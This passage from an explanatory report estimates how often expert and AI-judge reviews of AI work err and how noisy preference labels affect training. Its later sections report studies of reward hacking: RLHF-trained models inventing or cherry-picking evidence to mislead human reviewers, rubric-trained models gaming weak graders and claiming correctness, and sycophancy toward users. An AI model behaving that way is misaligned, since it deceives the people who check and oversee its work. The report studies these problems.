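| At least two of four judges approve | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of four approve | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four approve | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Requiring all four votes looks much better than requiring two by the stricter clinician's standard, but the three voting rules did about equally well by the more lenient clinician's. Unanimity probably helped by making a lenient panel stricter rather than better at telling good replies from bad ones. The differences could also be luck, since there were only 50 replies. Some of the shortened messages were also flawed because they could still be answered as they stood.

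### Adding human reviewers

An AI panel could replace the first two lawyers, with a human expert deciding only the cases on which it splits. In Afrasyab's study, the stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 replies, of which the AI judges had unanimously rejected six, split on ten and unanimously approved eight. Sending this clinician only the 13 split cases would have saved about three quarters of the clinician's work, but the eight unanimously approved replies, a third of the bad ones, would have got through. By the other clinician's standard, a third would also have got through (five of 15).

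The more lenient clinician would have done no better than the AI panel as a first check. The stricter clinician agreed with 74% of the panel's unanimous approvals but only 69% of the lenient clinician's.

Split votes seem to be a good reason to involve a person. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), one of the researchers rated 60 creative answers without seeing the verdicts of three AI judges. When the judges were unanimous, the researcher agreed with them on 75% of judgements. When they were split, the researcher agreed with the majority on 50%, a figure inferred from the published percentages. This is thin evidence because it comes from a single rater who helped design the study.

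Researchers who compare an AI judge with a panel of experts also need a fair benchmark. In the study of management advice, an AI judge's scores correlated with the average of the 16 experts much better than the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.158). But an average contains less noise than one person's scores, so anyone with similar views will match the average better than they match an individual. The model behind the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a typical expert's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The AI judge would have to exceed that to show that it tracks expert opinion better than an expert does.

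Unanimous approvals also need some checking, because they include the mistakes that every judge missed. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a method for factual claims that estimates when AI judges are likely to miss the same false claim, and sends those approvals to be checked against sources even if the whole panel agreed. For the legal memo, this would mean reading the termination clause in the contract.

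## A worked estimate: how often expert review of AI work would err

With a few assumptions, the company can use how often its lawyers disagree to estimate how often each of them is wrong. The simplest model is the one behind the Spearman–Brown formula:

score = true quality + error

True quality here means the average verdict of all qualified experts on a memo. The model makes four further assumptions:

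- One lawyer's error on a memo is unrelated to other lawyers' errors, to the memo's quality and to the same lawyer's errors on other memos.
- Errors are typically the same size for every lawyer and every memo.
- Quality and errors both follow bell curves.
- The memos vary in quality as much as the work on which researchers measured the experts' agreement.

Under this definition of true quality, a mistake that most experts share counts as the right answer. The model's error rates therefore include only errors from noise, and a shared bias would add to them.

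### From agreement to error rates

Suppose two lawyers each score memos P and Q. Subtracting Q's score from P's gives one difference for each lawyer, and the two differences correlate at r, just as the lawyers' scores do. If the differences have opposite signs, the lawyers prefer different memos. For bell curves, the chance of this is the angle whose cosine is r, divided by 180°. When r is 1, the angle is 0° and the lawyers never disagree. When r is 0, it is 90° and they disagree half the time. Written in radians, this gives:

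chance that two experts order a pair alike = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

One expert's scores correlate with true quality at √r, by the square-root rule, so:

chance that one expert orders a pair correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(√r) / π

With the wine judges' average correlation of 0.34, the first angle is 70° and the second is 54°. Two experts would therefore put 61% of pairs in the same order, and one expert would order 70% correctly. Accuracy is higher than agreement because when two experts disagree about a pair, only one of them is wrong.

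| Agreement between two experts (r) | Example | Two experts order a pair alike | One expert is right | The average of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.158 | Management advice | 55% | 63% | 70% |
| 0.34 | Wine judges | 61% | 70% | 78% |
| 0.50 | The three lawyers' invented scores | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.61 | GDPval, as worked out below | 71% | 78% | 86% |

The same formula covers pass-or-fail verdicts if the pass mark is at the average quality. With an r of 0.34, one lawyer would give the wrong verdict on 30% of memos. Most of the mistakes would be on memos near the pass mark, but a memo whose true quality is one standard deviation above the mark would still fail 24% of the time, and one two standard deviations above it would fail 8% of the time. These figures assume that all lawyers are equally strict, and differences in strictness would add mistakes.

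### Working backwards from GDPval

GDPval's graders agreed 70.8% of the time about whether an AI system's work or a professional's was better. The first formula turns this into an r of 0.61, and the second then gives a 78% chance that a single grader is right. The same agreement rate implies a kappa of about 0.4, which is consistent with an r of 0.61 because kappa describes win-or-lose verdicts, while r describes the finer opinions behind them.

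The 78% depends on how difficulty varies between pairs. In the bell-curve model, some pairs are very close and others are easy. If all pairs were equally hard, two graders, each with a chance p of being right, would agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time. Setting this to 0.708 gives a p of 82%.

If the graders are equally skilled and judge independently, 82% is the highest figure that any pattern of difficulty can give. The lowest is 71%, which would happen if everyone agreed on 42% of the pairs and effectively tossed a coin on the rest.

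The pattern matters more for panels. In the bell-curve model, the average of three graders' scores would be right on 86% of pairs. If all pairs were equally hard, a majority vote of three would be right on 92%. In the coin-toss case, extra graders would not help, because experts as a group have no preference on the disputed pairs.

Difficulty does seem to vary. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a reply that wrongly moves a meeting from 10 am to 2 pm, which almost anyone would reject, with a choice between practical help and sympathy, on which reasonable people differ. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, but they suggest 82% is too optimistic.

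Because GDPval's weaker AI systems made many of its comparisons easy, a grader would probably do worse than 78% when comparing two good memos.

### Two checks on the estimate

In *MedSonor* (2026), physicians compared medical answers from several AI systems. Two senior physicians agreed on 52.9% of the comparisons they both made, and junior physicians agreed with each other on 59.8%. Both figures are below the 61% that the model predicts for an r of 0.34. But the physicians could also declare a tie, which makes agreement less likely. The sample was also tiny. All six physicians had only 18 comparisons in common, and 52.9% probably means 9 out of 17.

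A better check would compare experts with something other than each other. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied Claude Opus 4.6's instructions to produce legal work at three intended levels of quality. When practising lawyers compared the versions in pairs, their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When lawyers instead scored each version against a list of criteria, their scores matched it only 54.2% of the time.

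The 66.9% is a little below the model's range of 70% to 78%. The lawyers may have been noisier than the wine judges, or they may have disagreed with the researchers about what makes legal work good. Combining the lawyers' comparisons produced rankings that correlated with the intended order at 0.908 on average, which suggests that most of their individual mistakes were noise. Each ranking used about 51 comparisons, or 17 for each pair of versions.

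The test has a serious weakness, though. The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who preferred longer documents would have appeared very accurate.

### Picking the best work

Suppose that instead of choosing between two memos, a lawyer scores a large batch and picks the top fifth. With an r of 0.34, a second lawyer would put only about 35% of those picks in the top fifth, compared with 20% by chance. About 49% of the first lawyer's picks would be in the top fifth by true quality. If panels of three made the picks, agreement with a second panel would rise to about 50%, and the share in the top fifth by true quality would rise to about 63%.

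The score of a chosen memo also tends to overstate its quality. When a lawyer scores ten memos and picks the highest, that memo comes first partly because it is good and partly because the lawyer's error happened to raise its score. On average, the highest of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but the memo's true quality is only √0.34 × 1.54, or about 0.9, standard deviations above the mean.

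The loss is larger when measured in points, because true quality varies less than the scores do. Suppose the scores average 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.

| | Average result |
|---|---|
| True quality of a memo chosen at random | 5.0 |
| Score of the memo that one lawyer likes best | 8.1 |
| True quality of that memo | 6.0 |
| True quality of the memo that three lawyers like best on average | 6.4 |
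| True quality of the best of the ten memos | 6.8 |

Asking for ten memos and choosing one is still worthwhile, since it gains a point over taking the first memo. But a company that reported the 8.1 as the quality of its AI system's work would overstate the improvement threefold. It could avoid this by having the chosen memo scored by a different lawyer who doesn't know it was chosen.

### What noisy labels do in training

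AI developers also use people's judgements to train their systems. They commonly ask people which of two answers is better and use the choices to train a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings. They then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods train the AI system directly on people's choices.

To measure the effect of noise, researchers need to know which choices are wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided this problem by treating one large reward model's scores as the truth and training smaller reward models on the large model's choices. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used the same idea in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, but added controlled amounts of noise. One type of noise was a bell-curve error added to the true score, as in the model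 above.

They trained a small language model to summarise posts and to hold conversations, and counted how often its answers beat those it gave before this training. When fewer than 30% of the choices were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the choices were wrong. The type of noise made little difference.

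A single expert with an r of 0.34 ranks 30% of pairs in the wrong order, and a single GDPval grader perhaps does so for 22%. Training on such choices should therefore still work, though not as well as training on error-free ones.

A rough calculation shows why each increase in the share of wrong choices does more damage than the last. If a share n of the choices are wrong, right choices outnumber wrong ones by 1 − 2n of the total. The number of choices needed for the same precision is proportional to 1/(1 − 2n)². A developer would need about 6 times as many choices if 30% were wrong as if none were, and 100 times as many if 45% were wrong.

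Random mistakes also partly averaged out in other simulations. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. Some random labels are correct by chance, so fewer than half the labels were wrong even then. Still, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% noise lowered the true quality of the results for every training method tested.

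Noise can also be hard to notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the labels on some pairs of answers and measured the gap between the reward model's scores for the better and worse answer. Swapping 16% of labels halved this gap for a small reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. Yet swapping 10% of labels lowered the small model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

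Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but their scores still rose as the number of candidates grew. This is a more extreme version of the company's 8.1.

Wu also found that swapping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than swapping those of the easiest 30%. Experts make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but those mistakes should do much less harm than Wu's swaps. Wu reversed every pair in the closest 30%, which makes the error consistent, while experts who could not tell two answers apart would still choose the better one about half the time.

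Noise seems to do more harm in training on questions with known answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and accuracy fell even when 20% to 30% of the answers in the key were wrong. One likely reason is that a wrong answer in the key penalises every correct attempt at that question, so the errors do not cancel out.

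Estimates of the noise in real training data vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 1.4% to 48% in public preference datasets. Noise of 48% would make a dataset little better than coin tosses, so some of these figures may reflect different ideas of a good answer rather than mistakes. Gao and his co-authors cite a narrower range of 20% to 40% for typical training data, which includes the 22% and 30% estimated here for single experts.

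### When errors follow a pattern

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, as developers train an AI system against a fixed reward model, the true quality of its answers rises at first and then often falls, even as the reward model's scores keep rising. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors, choosing answers by score improves quality by less than the scores suggest but never lowers it on average. The decline requires errors that recur in the same kinds of answer, so that training can make those answers more common.

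In Wu's experiment, for example, the more labels were wrong, the more closely the reward model's scores followed the length of the answers. Human graders may be swayed by similar features. If lawyers tend to trust a memo that cites many cases, training on their approval will favour memos with many citations, whether or not the citations are relevant.

### How far wine and the trades resemble AI work

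The 0.34 comes from wine and may not apply to legal memos, but it is a plausible value. In the studies of AI work, single raters had an ICC of 0.27 for diabetes advice and 0.57 for audiology cases. The larger problem is that AI work may break the model's assumptions in ways that wine and wiring do not.

AI work is often long. Wine judges can each taste the whole wine in a few sips, but two lawyers reading an eight-page memo may check different pages closely. If the AI misread a clause, their scores will depend on whether they happened to find the mistake, and such large, occasional errors in scores don't follow a bell curve.

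AI systems can also produce far more work than people can check. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse data on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and gave different agents opposite beliefs about the answer. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one, and agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite conclusions. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. GDPval's expert graders took over an hour per comparison, so one agent could write at least four reports in that time.

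Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields judged each of 40 such reports, without knowing that AI agents had written them. A majority found no major error in 78% of the reports. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the opposing conclusions came from sound analyses, but it is weak evidence because the reviewers agreed so little. On average, a reviewer passed 69% of the reports. If three reviewers each passed 69% at random, a majority would pass about 77%.

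The study's measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, was 0.30. Together with the pass rate, this implies that two reviewers agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 57% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.06. The reports may have been too similar in quality for anyone to tell apart.

Even a perfect reviewer would have had trouble judging these reports, because they did not show the other 99 models. Wineries can do something similar by entering ten competitions and advertising the one gold medal, but entering a competition costs much more than running another analysis. A company that receives AI-written research should therefore ask for a record of everything the agent tried.

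### Work shaped to please its graders

A winemaker may adjust a wine to suit competition judges, but developers train AI systems on graders' approval over thousands of examples. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects human reviewers. People judged an AI system's answers from before and after such training, with three minutes for each question about a long text and ten minutes for each computer program. The answers were barely more correct after training, but people approved them more often.

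| Task and training signal | Reviewers' error rate before | Reviewers' error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, using approval of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, using general preferences between chatbots | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, using two simple tests that imitate people's checks | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Noise alone can't explain an error rate of 58.5%, because the reviewers were choosing which of two answers was right and a coin toss would have been wrong only 50% of the time. Something in the trained system's arguments misled many reviewers in the same direction, and the panel formula would greatly underestimate how often a panel of such reviewers would err. Wen and colleagues found that the system had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. The models are now old and the reviewers had little time, so specialists with a full day might do much better.

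The more recent measurements mostly use AI graders. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with an AI grader checking its answers against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger AI judges whether they agreed with the grader about the criteria it had newly marked as met.

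With a weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Often the answer met only part of a criterion, or the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

However, a better grader did not fix the problems with the list of criteria. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, while judges who did not use them preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, probably because most of the criteria rewarded including something. All the judges were AI systems, so the size of the gap may partly reflect their own tastes.

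In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models trained on similar lists gained credit by claiming that their answers were correct. Human experts would presumably notice such a crude trick, but they might be slower to notice a confident tone.

Some evidence also comes from human experts. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a tutoring system whose developers trained it to score higher on a measure of good teaching. Educators who saw its work on 30 cases before and after this training thought it had become worse, and many complained that it kept repeating the same type of activity. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the AI systems whose clinical answers people preferred were not reliably more accurate or less harmful.

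Users may even penalise accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one AI model under different instructions, with a user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 59.6% with no special instructions. But in separate conversations about policy and writing, people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying. These people were ordinary users rather than experts checking work, and they might have judged it differently if they had known which answers were right.

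Training on people's preferences may not be the main cause of this agreeableness, which researchers call sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three small open models. Most of it was already present before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Larger commercial models may differ, but outside researchers can't repeat the test on them because their developers don't publish the intermediate stages. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found sycophancy in every model it tested, including leading ones from September 2026, and no significant trend since 2024.

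So a lawyer at the company who tells the AI system which conclusion to expect will probably get a memo that supports it, and may then judge that memo poorly. Someone else should review it. An AI system that did worse work without disclosing it would be a separate problem that no estimate based on experts' disagreement would cover, because it is not noise.
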